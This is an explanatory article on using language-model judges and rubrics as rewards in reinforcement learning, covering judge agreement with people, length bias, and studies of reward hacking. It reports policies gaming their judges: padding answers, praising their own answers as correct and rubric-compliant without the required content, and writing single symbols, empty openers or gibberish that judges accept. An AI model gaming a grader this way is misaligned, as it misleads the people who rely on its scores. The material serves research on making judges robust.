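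A judge that wrongly accepts a bad answer gives the policy an error to exploit, whereas wrongly rejecting a good answer wastes a useful example. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, a judge agreed with people on 88.3% of answers. It rejected about 15% of the answers that people considered correct, often because they were accurate but not specific enough, and accepted only about 3% of the incorrect ones.

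A judge can also grade an answer from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the reference. This works for open-ended questions, but the reference may be only one of many good answers.

### What rubric training achieved

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, with GRPO on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini was the judge, and larger OpenAI models wrote the rubrics using reference answers. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians, the best rubric-trained policy scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on simple grades.

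In a further experiment, they trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on another 1,000:

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Grade without a reference answer | 23.9% |
| Grade against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference | 35.9% |

Much of the improvement came from giving the judge question-specific information, as either a reference or a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method clearly beat grading against a reference, but the table shows a difference of only 0.3 percentage points. The weights also seem to have mattered little. In a related test, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged.

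gpt-4o-mini graded the HealthBench answers and had also supplied the reward. The physicians' criteria make the test more independent than repeating the training score, but a policy that had learned to suit gpt-4o-mini's quirks would still score higher. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, is less exposed to this problem, and the relative gain over simple grades there was at most 7%.

In later work, *Autorubric* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on prompts with about seven expert-written criteria each, and the model's average rubric score rose modestly, from 0.756 to 0.795. The test had only 81 prompts, and the researchers had also used them to choose the best version of the model, so the true gain is probably smaller. The answers became a third shorter, so the higher score didn't come from writing more.

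The gains may also be limited to the subject the model was trained on. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a similar Qwen model on medical rubrics before testing the effect of planting a bias in the judge. Without the planted bias, the model's HealthBench score rose from 42.8 to 47.4, but its score on Arena-Hard, a test of general requests, barely changed, and its writing test score fell from 4.5 to 4.1.

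Researchers are still looking for better sources of rubrics. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trained models to write rubrics for research reports and found that rubrics written for each question matched human preferences better than general ones. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, draw on subject-matter experts instead. The evidence described here that rubric training brings improvement consists of judges' scores and benchmark results, without the direct human comparisons that support direct RLAIF.

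### How a judge differs from a toxicity classifier

Unlike a toxicity classifier, a judge can read the user's request, the earlier conversation and a reference answer. It can therefore treat an insult aimed at the user differently from the same insult in a story the user asked for. Whether it makes this distinction correctly depends on the model.

A judge also learns what words such as "harmful" and "accurate" mean mainly from the text it was trained on, rather than from annotators' labels. Bai and colleagues found that larger language models were better at recognizing the more harmful of two answers, even without special training for the task. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that models that reason better also tend to make better judges. Developers can thus get a better judge by switching to a better general model, but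 they can't look up its definition of "harmful" in a labeling guide.

Developers can also redirect or improve a judge without retraining it, because it follows written instructions. *Open Rubric System* (2026) left a large Qwen model unchanged and improved only the written guidance it used to create rubrics. On a Chinese test of how well scorers predict preferences, the Qwen model scored 82.3, while the best open reward model that returns only a number scored 79.6.

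However, rewriting a judge's rubric has limits. Wahi revised one over six rounds to bring the judge's ratings of code closer to reference ratings, but the improvement leveled off. Only a rule about the order of the judge's output helped reliably. This is one engineer's report, and another model supplied the reference ratings for 39 of the 54 code samples, so it doesn't show how well a judge can learn to follow human experts.

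### When is a judge frozen?

A judge with fixed weights can still score the same text differently, because its reward also depends on the prompt, the rubric, the software that reads the verdict and how the judge chooses its tokens. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time when they always chose the most likely token, but as little as 70% of the time with ordinary random sampling. This random variation makes the reward noisy but doesn't change which texts score higher on average.

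A hosted judge can also change without notice, as the Perspective API did. Using a dated version, such as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o that Wang, Zhang and Choi used, reduces this risk until the company withdraws that version. Developers who download an open model need to save the prompt and settings too.

A policy's answers can be graded by a frozen copy of the model it started from or by the current policy itself. In Lee and colleagues' dialogue experiment, the judge and the policy started as the same model, but the judge stayed frozen while training changed the policy. If the current policy graded its own answers, each update would also change the judge. An update that made the policy write more flattery might also make it score flattery higher, and nothing outside the policy would correct the change.

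A judge's rubric can change while its weights stay fixed. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods in which models write and revise their own rubrics during training. A judge with a changing rubric can respond to new behavior in the policy, but its scores from early and late in training are no longer comparable.

### How well do judges agree with people?

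Norman and colleagues compared their 21 judges, including leading models from early 2026, with people's preferences in MT-Bench. When people preferred one of two answers, the judges chose the same one 79% to 85% of the time. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, so researchers also use Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On MT-Bench, kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51.

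Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between percentage agreement and kappa to chance, but chance probably doesn't explain all of it. The best judge had 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.511. If both figures covered the same verdicts, chance agreement would have to be 69%, but it would be only 50% with two equally common verdicts. The percentage leaves out pairs that people called a tie, and kappa apparently includes them, so much of the gap may come from disagreement about ties.

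A judge that does well on one kind of question may do poorly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. Kappa on JudgeBench ranged from 0.27 to 0.88.

Agreement tends to be higher when judges assess individual rubric items. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the judge agreed with human annotators on 89.3% of 664 items from answers that a policy wrote at different stages of training, with a kappa of 0.76, though the annotators were two of the paper's authors. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which looks for undesirable behavior in AI responses, a judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time, and can hardly be expected to do much better, since people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time.

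Agreement varies widely between the criteria in these averages. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), several judges voted on responses to users who showed signs of psychosis. Their agreement with human raters ranged from a kappa of 0.97 for detecting a missing referral to 0.34 for detecting embellishment. A policy trained on the sum of such items would get a reward that is reliable for some criteria but not others.

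A judge's measured agreement with humans also depends on which human opinion counts as correct. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies and found a median agreement of 83% between judges and experts. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51%.

A judge used for training has to assess text written by a language model, and it may not do this well even if it agrees closely with human graders on text written by people. *BenGER* (2026) tested whether a judge could replace an expert in grading solutions to German legal cases. The judge passed the test on solutions written by people but failed on those written by language models. The correlation between its scores and human scores for the correctness of the legal result was 0.76 on the human solutions and 0.62 on the model solutions.

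## Why do length and style earn reward?

A judge can agree with people about most answers and still give higher scores for a feature that doesn't improve them. Length is the best-studied example. Whether greater length raises or lowers the reward depends on how the scorer calculates it.

### Scorers that deduct and scorers that add

A toxicity classifier does not reward a harmless text for being longer, and each added sentence could contain an insult or trigger a false alarm. The extreme case is an empty text. In *GLaM*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested a Google language model on 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The Perspective API does not accept empty texts, so they assigned empty continuations a toxicity of 0.0, the best possible score, and noted that an empty reply could stand for a chatbot that refuses to respond. They used this rule for evaluation, but a training run with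 the same rule would give empty texts the highest reward.

Whether a policy would learn to produce empty texts depends on the weight of the KL penalty, $\beta$. Suppose the starting model stops immediately in one text out of 1,000, empty texts score 0 for toxicity, all other texts score 0.1, and the reward is the negative of the score. Under the best policy, empty texts then make up 0.3% of the output at $\beta = 0.1$ and 96% at $\beta = 0.01$.

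The toxicity experiments provide little evidence about why length and style earn reward, because they used only short texts. Adding harmless sentences to a text that contains an insult can also raise its reward, because they dilute the insult.

A rubric mostly favors longer answers, because each item that an answer satisfies adds to the reward. Suppose each claim in an answer independently has a 5% chance of satisfying a given item. With 10 claims, the chance that at least one satisfies it is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%, and with 30 claims it is 79%. If one claim in five is wrong, the longer answer contains six errors instead of two, but these don't reduce its reward unless some item penalizes errors.

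A scorer can thus favor short texts if it counts faults, or long texts if it counts merits. The direction of this bias varies even among scorers of quality. *Penalizing Length* (2025) reports a bias against longer translations in the translation-quality metrics it examines.

### The early evidence on judges

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng and colleagues described judges' preference for long answers. They took answers that contained a list, had a model reword the items, and added the reworded list to the original answer. The padded answer was longer but contained no new information, so a judge that preferred it was rewarding length alone. GPT-4 preferred the padded answer much less often than the other judges they tested.

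Reward models trained on human preferences also favor longer answers, and Singhal and colleagues showed in 2023 that they learn this bias from the preference data. *Penalizing Length* reports that a reward based on length alone reproduced much of the improvement from training against a full reward model, so some of the apparent improvement was only added length.

The preference for length also distorted public rankings. AlpacaEval has a judge compare a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model and reports how often the model wins, so a model could climb the ranking by writing more. Dubois and colleagues corrected for this in 2024 with a length-controlled version, which fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. In simplified form,

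$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,d + c\,h$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer to the baseline's, $d$ measures the difference in length, and $h$ measures the difficulty of the instruction. The constant $a$ represents the model's advantage apart from length and difficulty. Setting $d$ to zero estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

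Suppose that for an average instruction, where $h$ is zero, $a$ is 0.2 and the length term $b\,d$ is 0.8. The ordinary win rate is 73%, and the length-controlled win rate is 55%. But the regression doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail, so if longer answers win because of the detail, the correction removes credit for that too.

A more direct measurement uses pairs in which one answer is known to be better. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as

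$$\text{length bias} = \text{accuracy when the better answer is longer} - \text{accuracy when it is shorter}$$

A judge that is right 85% of the time when the better answer is longer and 60% of the time when it is shorter has a length bias of 0.25. A negative value would mean that the judge favors short answers.

The same work shows why a judge's average accuracy can hide such a bias. It tested judges that compare answers about images. These judges tended to prefer the more informative answer, usually the longer one, even when it was wrong. In the original test set, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. Training a policy against a judge can cause a similar shift, because it makes long answers more common whether or not they are better.

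### Length under a rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions, with GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, judging each answer against a rubric for that question. Three leading models from different companies then compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's. When given the rubric, these judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the starting model's on 78.4%.

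The judges also rated the answers without the rubric on scales from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The answers had become much longer and contained more factual claims, including more incorrect ones.

One explanation is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 rubric items by what they check. Items that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight. Items that require the judge to verify a claim, or that require something to be absent, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of satisfied items rose from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% in the second. After weighting, the first change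 added about 13 percentage points to the reward and the second subtracted about 0.2.

Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble. Even the physicians' rubrics in HealthBench put 76.1% of their weight on the presence of something. This imbalance is correlated with longer answers, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a second policy on rebalanced rubrics to test whether it causes them.

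Much of the incentive to write more seems to come from the rubric rather than from the judge's own preferences. Without a rubric, the same three models scored the long answers lower, which complicates the older view that judges simply prefer long answers. The lower scores may be partly due to the rating form, which listed conciseness as a separate quality. The comparison also included no human raters.

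Rubric training does not always lengthen answers. In *Autorubric*, answers became a third shorter while the rubric score rose. Extra length can also be useful, as when a derivation includes all its steps.

### Planting one preference in a judge

Style is harder to study than length, because an ordinary judge has many preferences at once and nobody has a perfect measure of the quality underneath. Wang, Hao and colleagues avoided both problems by planting a known preference themselves. In their environment, CHERRL, one judge grades an answer against the rubric, which gives a clean score $r_{\text{clean}}$ between 0 and 1. A second judge checks only whether the answer has a chosen feature, and returns $b = 1$ if it does and $b = 0$ otherwise. The policy's reward is

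$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

The researchers record the clean score and the bonus separately, so they can see when the policy starts to earn the bonus in ways that lower quality. To check the clean score, two of them used the same rubrics to grade answers from 24 points in training. Their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, so the clean score is a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for quality.

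The researchers trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO and used the larger Qwen3.5-27B for both judges. The planted preferences were for particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a fixed format. For example, the format bonus on one task rewarded answers with three explicit parts, and one word bonus rewarded closings such as "feel free". The researchers tested each preference on two tasks, following instructions (using the VerInstruct dataset) and answering the medical questions in HealthBench.

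Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, where the reward kept climbing while the clean score leveled off or fell. The researchers date its onset to the step at which two signals have both passed a threshold: the gap between the reward and the clean score, and the share of top-scoring answers with the planted feature. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried twelve combinations of thresholds and took the most common result.

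The table lists the onsets and the odds ratios explained below. The last column shows the trained policy's performance on IFBench (a test of following instructions) for the VerInstruct runs and on HealthBench for the others.

| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
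| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | Blessing phrases | not given | no hacking | not given |
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | Format | not given | no hacking | not given |

Training with the clean judge alone raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Adding a bonus for words or for blessing phrases erased most of that gain, and adding one for self-praise lowered the score to 36.1, well below the starting point. On IFBench, the clean judge raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3, while all three hacked policies ended below 31.7.

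A general benchmark can miss this damage. On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares answers to general requests, the policy trained on VerInstruct with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the one trained with the clean judge. The researchers suspect that Arena-Hard's judge favors some of the same habits.

### Why some preferences come to light sooner

The policy's input doesn't include the bonus, so training can reinforce the rewarded feature only after the policy produces it by chance. If one answer in 1,000 has the feature and the algorithm samples 16 answers per prompt, only about 1.6% of the groups contain an example to reinforce. The researchers attribute the two runs without hacking to this rarity. Blessings are unusual in replies to technical instructions, and rigid formats are unusual in medical advice.

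They also looked at whether the feature already went with good answers. For the first 60 training steps, before any hacking had begun, they computed an odds ratio. Let $B$ mean that an answer has the planted feature and $T$ that its clean score is above 0.5. Then

$$\text{OR} = \frac{P(B \mid T)\,/\,(1 - P(B \mid T))}{P(B \mid \text{not } T)\,/\,(1 - P(B \mid \text{not } T))}$$

Suppose 20 of 100 good answers and 10 of 100 poor answers end with a blessing. The odds of a blessing are 20 to 80, or 0.25, for good answers and 10 to 90, or about 0.11, for poor ones, so the odds ratio is 2.25. A ratio of 1 would mean that blessings are equally common in both groups, and a ratio below 1 would mean that they are more common in poor answers.

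A high odds ratio should speed up discovery even without the bonus. Training makes good answers more likely, so a feature that tends to occur in them also becomes more frequent. The bonus then has more examples to reinforce. With a low odds ratio, the clean score discourages the feature and delays its spread.

The table broadly fits this explanation, since the onset tends to come later when the odds ratio is lower. Most of the support comes from self-praise, which had an odds ratio of about 0.55 and an onset after step 450 on both tasks. The pattern is weak among the other features. The odds ratios for the VerInstruct format and the HealthBench words are nearly equal, at 0.86 and 0.91, yet their onsets are 210 steps apart. When the researchers repeated these two settings with other bonus sizes, each odds ratio moved by about 0.1, so a difference of 0.05 means little. Six runs are also too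 few to separate the effect of the odds ratio from the effects of other differences between the features.

The size of the bonus mattered less than one might expect. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset from step 133 to step 70 for the HealthBench words, but only from step 316 to step 262 for the VerInstruct format.

Once the policy discovers a habit, the habit seems to spread faster if it is easier for the policy to produce. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the words every time, self-praise 95% of the time and the format 66% of the time. With a bonus of 0.5, the HealthBench phrase went from 20% to 60% of the relevant answers in 18 steps. The VerInstruct format took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, and about as many with a smaller or larger bonus.

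On both tasks, self-praise was the last preference that the policy found and the one that lowered its score the most. One possible reason is the low odds ratio. If self-praise occurs mostly in poor answers, reinforcing the answers that contain it also reinforces whatever made them poor.

### Self-praise and flattery without a planted bonus

CHERRL shows how a policy responds to a preference planted in the judge. Ordinary judges also reward self-praise. Mahmoud and colleagues cite 2025 work by He and colleagues in which policies fooled the judge by writing long evaluations of their own answers.

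Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, first trained small models to imitate answers from a larger model that could see the rubric, then continued with reinforcement learning against a judge, Qwen3-32B. On science questions, the models increasingly described their own answers as correct, complete and well structured. After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged such language in 75.2% of the answers.

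One task was to derive a formula from statistical physics. The policy's answer included statements that it presented each step, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. The judge gave it full marks, although it did not contain the derivation. Another policy's answer, which did write out formulas, got 0.648.

The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with an added instruction not to give credit to an answer merely for claiming to be correct or to meet the rubric. The policy's average score across all answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Since only the flagged answers were regraded, they lost about 0.57 each on average. The judge could notice the missing content, but its original instructions had asked only for true or false on each item, without explanations.

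The policy may have picked up the habit before reinforcement learning began. The larger model had instructions to maximize its rubric score without mentioning the rubric, and some of its answers may have contained such claims for the small model to copy. A second group of policies learned by writing their own answers while the larger model supplied its probabilities for each next token. After the same reinforcement learning, the keyword search flagged only 1.7% of their answers, and regrading lowered their score only from 0.894 to 0.889. The judge had the same weakness in both cases, but the second group produced the kind of text that exploits it less often, as the CHERRL results would suggest.

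It is less clear how much lasting damage the self-praise did. In the paper's final comparison, a different judge had to quote supporting text before giving credit. Policies trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning still scored 0.68 and 0.82 on the science questions, depending on their size, so the collapse to 0.404 may be specific to one model or one stage of training.

Flattery praises the user rather than the answer, and the evidence that judges reward it in ordinary rubric training is weaker. Wang, Hao and colleagues list a flattering tone among the failures that earlier projects reported. The blessing phrases they studied resemble mild flattery, and the medical policy learned to exploit the judge's preference for them sooner than any other preference. Warm closing remarks were about as common in its good answers as in its poor ones, so the clean score did not penalize them.

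### What happens when designers penalize length

The obvious reply to padding is to charge for it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty from the reward:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n(y)}{100}$$

Here $n(y)$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $\lambda$ was 0, 4 or 8. The scorer was a reward model trained on preferences, not a prompted judge. Each setting had four runs.

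With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. The model's accuracy did not change on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, but it fell from 0.56 to 0.41 on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself. The confidence it expressed rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a worse predictor of whether it was right. These changes did not happen without the penalty, so the penalty caused them, not reinforcement learning itself.

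A plausible reason is that mentioning an alternative or admitting doubt makes an answer longer, and reward models tend to favor a confident tone anyway. Under a length penalty, dropping these qualifications raises the reward both by shortening the answer and by making it sound more confident. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, because removing one way to score highly makes the policy rely more on others.

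A length penalty could encourage flattery in the same way. The researchers examined 14,375 responses from eight models to people who had described a personal conflict and whom Reddit users had judged in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. In the training experiment, however, the penalty did not measurably change how often the model gave in to a user.

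Correcting the reward model's scores for length is no more reliable than penalizing each token. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published method that estimates how much of a reward model's score comes from length and subtracts it. Across five reward models, the average correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But that figure pools answers to different prompts, while a policy improves by choosing among answers to the same prompt. When answers to the same prompt were compared after the correction, the four best reward models tended to score shorter answers higher on general requests, and for three of them this bias was stronger than their original length bias, whichever its direction. On mathematics problems, all five tended to score longer answers higher.

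A correction can increase the bias it is meant to reduce when applied to texts unlike those used to fit it. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), the correlation between length and reward in one model rose from 0.369 to 0.441 after a length correction. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) trained models on preferences over several rounds and found that a length penalty reduced length only to a limited extent.

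Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published attempts to remove a bias from preference-based training, and none provided enough evidence to show that the bias had disappeared rather than shifted elsewhere. A shorter average answer is not enough to show this. The reviewers recommend training a policy against the corrected reward, then measuring the length, confidence and flattery of its answers along with their accuracy.

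### Rewriting the rubric

A rewritten rubric or grading prompt can target padding and self-praise without penalizing every word. The instruction to ignore claims of correctness lowered the self-praising policy's score by more than 0.4 and barely changed the other's, so it was far more selective than a length penalty. But Wang, Shi and colleagues used it to grade finished answers, not to train a policy. A policy trained against the new instruction might learn to answer properly, or it might find another kind of text that the judge overrates. In a separate run, where the larger model was not told to maximize its score, the policy learned to write outlines that earned credit without the required content.

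Mahmoud and colleagues report that He and colleagues added rubric criteria that penalize attempts to fool the judge. Such criteria can only cover tricks that someone has already seen. *RubricArmor* (2026) aims to repair defects in a rubric before training starts. It also describes another method, Rubric Dropout, which omits a random selection of criteria at each step so that the policy never trains on the same rubric twice.

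The simplest way to discourage padding would be to penalize errors and irrelevant material more heavily. Suppose a rubric has ten items, each worth 0.1, and an extra paragraph has a 30% chance of satisfying one more. The paragraph adds 0.03 to the expected reward. If it also has a 20% chance of containing an error, a penalty of 0.15 per error cancels the gain. Unlike a flat penalty for length, this would not reduce the reward for a correct and relevant paragraph. But the judge would have to find the errors, and checking whether a claim is true is harder than checking whether an answer mentions it. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest reweighting rubrics and adding penalties of this kind, but have not yet tested either.

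## Which of a judge's flaws will a policy find?

Judges that compare an answer with a reference can also mark text as correct when it contains no answer, whereas padding and self-praise usually come with some attempt at one. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. It had learned to write only phrases that introduce a solution, and the judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, kept marking them as correct.

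### How often judges accept an empty answer

Zhao and colleagues then tried ten empty responses on questions from five benchmarks, ranging from school arithmetic to competition mathematics and general knowledge. Some were openers in English or another language, and others were a single punctuation mark or a blank space. None answered the question, so every acceptance was a false positive.

The table shows each judge's average false-positive rate over all responses and benchmarks, and its highest rate for a single response on a single benchmark. The last column gives each judge's agreement with people on 500 ordinary answers, measured by Cohen's kappa.

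| Judge | Average | Highest | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | not given |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not given |

A judge's agreement with people is a poor predictor of how often it accepts empty responses. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, but it accepted empty responses more than four times as often. It also accepted them far more often than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, so a larger judge isn't necessarily safer. The rate also varies with the type of question. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted under 1% of the empty responses to general-knowledge questions and 28% of those to competition problems.

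Some newer judges still have the flaw. Lyu and colleagues tested two open Qwen models from 2026 on 471 mathematics problems. One accepted a single symbol as the correct answer to 85% of the problems, while the other accepted each tested pattern at most 1.5% of the time.

The rates also depend heavily on the judge's prompt. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-72B on 13 kinds of misleading answer, and it accepted an average of only 1.2% of the answers. They left the question out of the prompt and instructed the judge to reject nonsense. When Zhao and colleagues left out the question, Qwen2.5-72B's average rate fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on one set of mathematics problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general reasoning questions.

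Even without the question, the exact wording of the prompt seems to matter. With Zhao and colleagues' version, Qwen2.5-7B accepted each empty response at most about 22% of the time on any benchmark. When Lyu and colleagues tested the same model with Huang and colleagues' prompt, it accepted one of those responses on 86% of problems. The problems also differed, so the prompt may not explain the whole gap. Still, a published false-positive rate is a poor substitute for testing a judge with the prompt and questions that the training run will use.

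### A flaw that the policy leaves alone

A flaw found when testing a judge does not always appear in training. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on mathematics with GRPO and no KL penalty. A program first compared each answer with the reference. Such programs almost never accept a wrong answer but do reject some correct ones, so a judge, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, rechecked every answer the program rejected. Adding the judge raised the policy's average score on six benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3.

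The researchers then fine-tuned the judge to check answers better. Among answers that the program had rejected, the judge now recognized 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. But about 450 iterations into training the policy, the reward suddenly rose while the share of answers that GPT-4o considered correct fell steeply. The policy had started to write single symbols or long stretches of gibberish. Its best benchmark average was 55.6, so most of the benefit of having a judge was gone. On the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, the policy trained with the fine-tuned judge scored 35.9, below both the 41.4 it reached with the program alone and the 36.4 it had before training.

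The original judge had the same kinds of flaw as the fine-tuned judge. In a separate test, the original judge accepted answers made of symbols 24% of the time and gibberish 21% of the time, compared with 30% and 11% for the fine-tuned judge. Yet the policy exploited only the fine-tuned judge. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to exploit the original judge. But writing a single symbol takes no skill, and a policy with the same starting weights learned to do it against the fine-tuned judge.

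One reason is that these rates are averages over many different strings. Lyu and colleagues later tested one of the symbols that Huang and colleagues' policy had learned to write. The fine-tuned judge accepted it on 63% of problems and the original judge on 13%. The rate for a single string could differ from the average for its kind by up to 67 percentage points. The other reason is that a policy gains nothing from a flaw, however large, if it never writes the text that triggers it.

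### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues combine these two parts in one number. Let $\hat p$ be the share of the starting policy's answers that follow a pattern, FPR the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern, and $N$ the number of answers in each training step. The pattern's exposure is

$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot \hat p \cdot \text{FPR}$$

This is the number of rewards that the pattern can be expected to earn per step at the start of training. Suppose that the policy writes 256 answers per step. It produces one pattern 2% of the time, and the judge accepts it 61% of the time. It produces another pattern 0.5% of the time, and the judge accepts that one 90% of the time. The exposures are

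$$256 \times 0.02 \times 0.61 \approx 3.1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 256 \times 0.005 \times 0.90 \approx 1.2$$

The policy should first learn the pattern that starts out earning nearly three times as many rewards. The other pattern would look more dangerous in a test of the judge alone, because the judge accepts it 90% of the time.

This prediction is hard to test with an ordinary policy. Lyu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and only 19 of its 174,760 answers followed any of the 14 kinds of pattern they studied. These included symbols, gibberish, instructions addressed to the grader and unsupported claims that the answer was correct. Even a judge that accepted all 19 answers would give an exposure below 0.03. They therefore planted the patterns in the policy. They took 2,000 of its own correct answers, replaced about a quarter of them with pattern texts, and fine-tuned the policy on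 the resulting set.

The researchers prepared three starting policies and rotated the shares so that each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one policy, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third, regardless of how often the judges accepted it. Outside such an experiment, judges may tend to accept the same formats that policies often write, and it would be hard to tell whether the judge's acceptance or the policy's habit caused the exploitation.

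### What happened in training

The researchers trained these policies for 300 steps on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The judge's verdict was the only reward, and there was no KL penalty. A separate program that had no influence on training checked whether the answers were correct. Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 test problems twice. A pattern counted as exploited if it appeared in wrong answers that the judge accepted and the share of such answers had risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row.

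The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of 36 runs across seven judges. Each time, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is the false-positive rate multiplied by the frequency. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of the 12 runs and was the most frequent in only 2. In 5 runs it was neither. The researchers had recorded every exposure before training began.

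The 12 runs began from only three starting policies, so the result of 12 out of 12 is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems. The false-positive rate alone is also a good predictor. Over the 24 runs with the four main judges, it separated exploited from unexploited patterns with an AUC of 0.937, compared with 0.974 for exposure. There are many patterns that judges hardly ever accept, and testing the judge is enough to rule those out. Exposure adds the most when a judge has several serious flaws.

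Six further runs, each with its own starting policy, tested exposure more directly. The researchers planted only two patterns at a time, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that one pattern was more frequent and the judge accepted the other more often. In all six runs, the policy exploited the pattern with the higher exposure first. The table's percentages show how often the starting policy produced each pattern and how often the judge accepted it. "Takeover" is the step at which the policy began to exploit the other pattern as well.

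| Run | Exploited first | Exposure | Other pattern | Exposure | Predicted step | Actual step | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% × 61% | 3.33 | 0.6% × 90% | 1.35 | 82 | 60 | none |
| 2 | 2.2% × 61% | 3.37 | 0.4% × 90% | 0.89 | 81 | 50 | 70 |
| 3 | 2.5% × 69% | 4.33 | 0.7% × 86% | 1.46 | 62 | 40 | 50 |
| 4 | 2.6% × 69% | 4.55 | 0.6% × 86% | 1.24 | 59 | 40 | 170 |
| 5 | 1.4% × 90% | 3.23 | 1.9% × 30% | 1.43 | 84 | 60 | none |
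| 6 | 1.6% × 90% | 3.66 | 2.0% × 30% | 1.55 | 74 | 50 | none |

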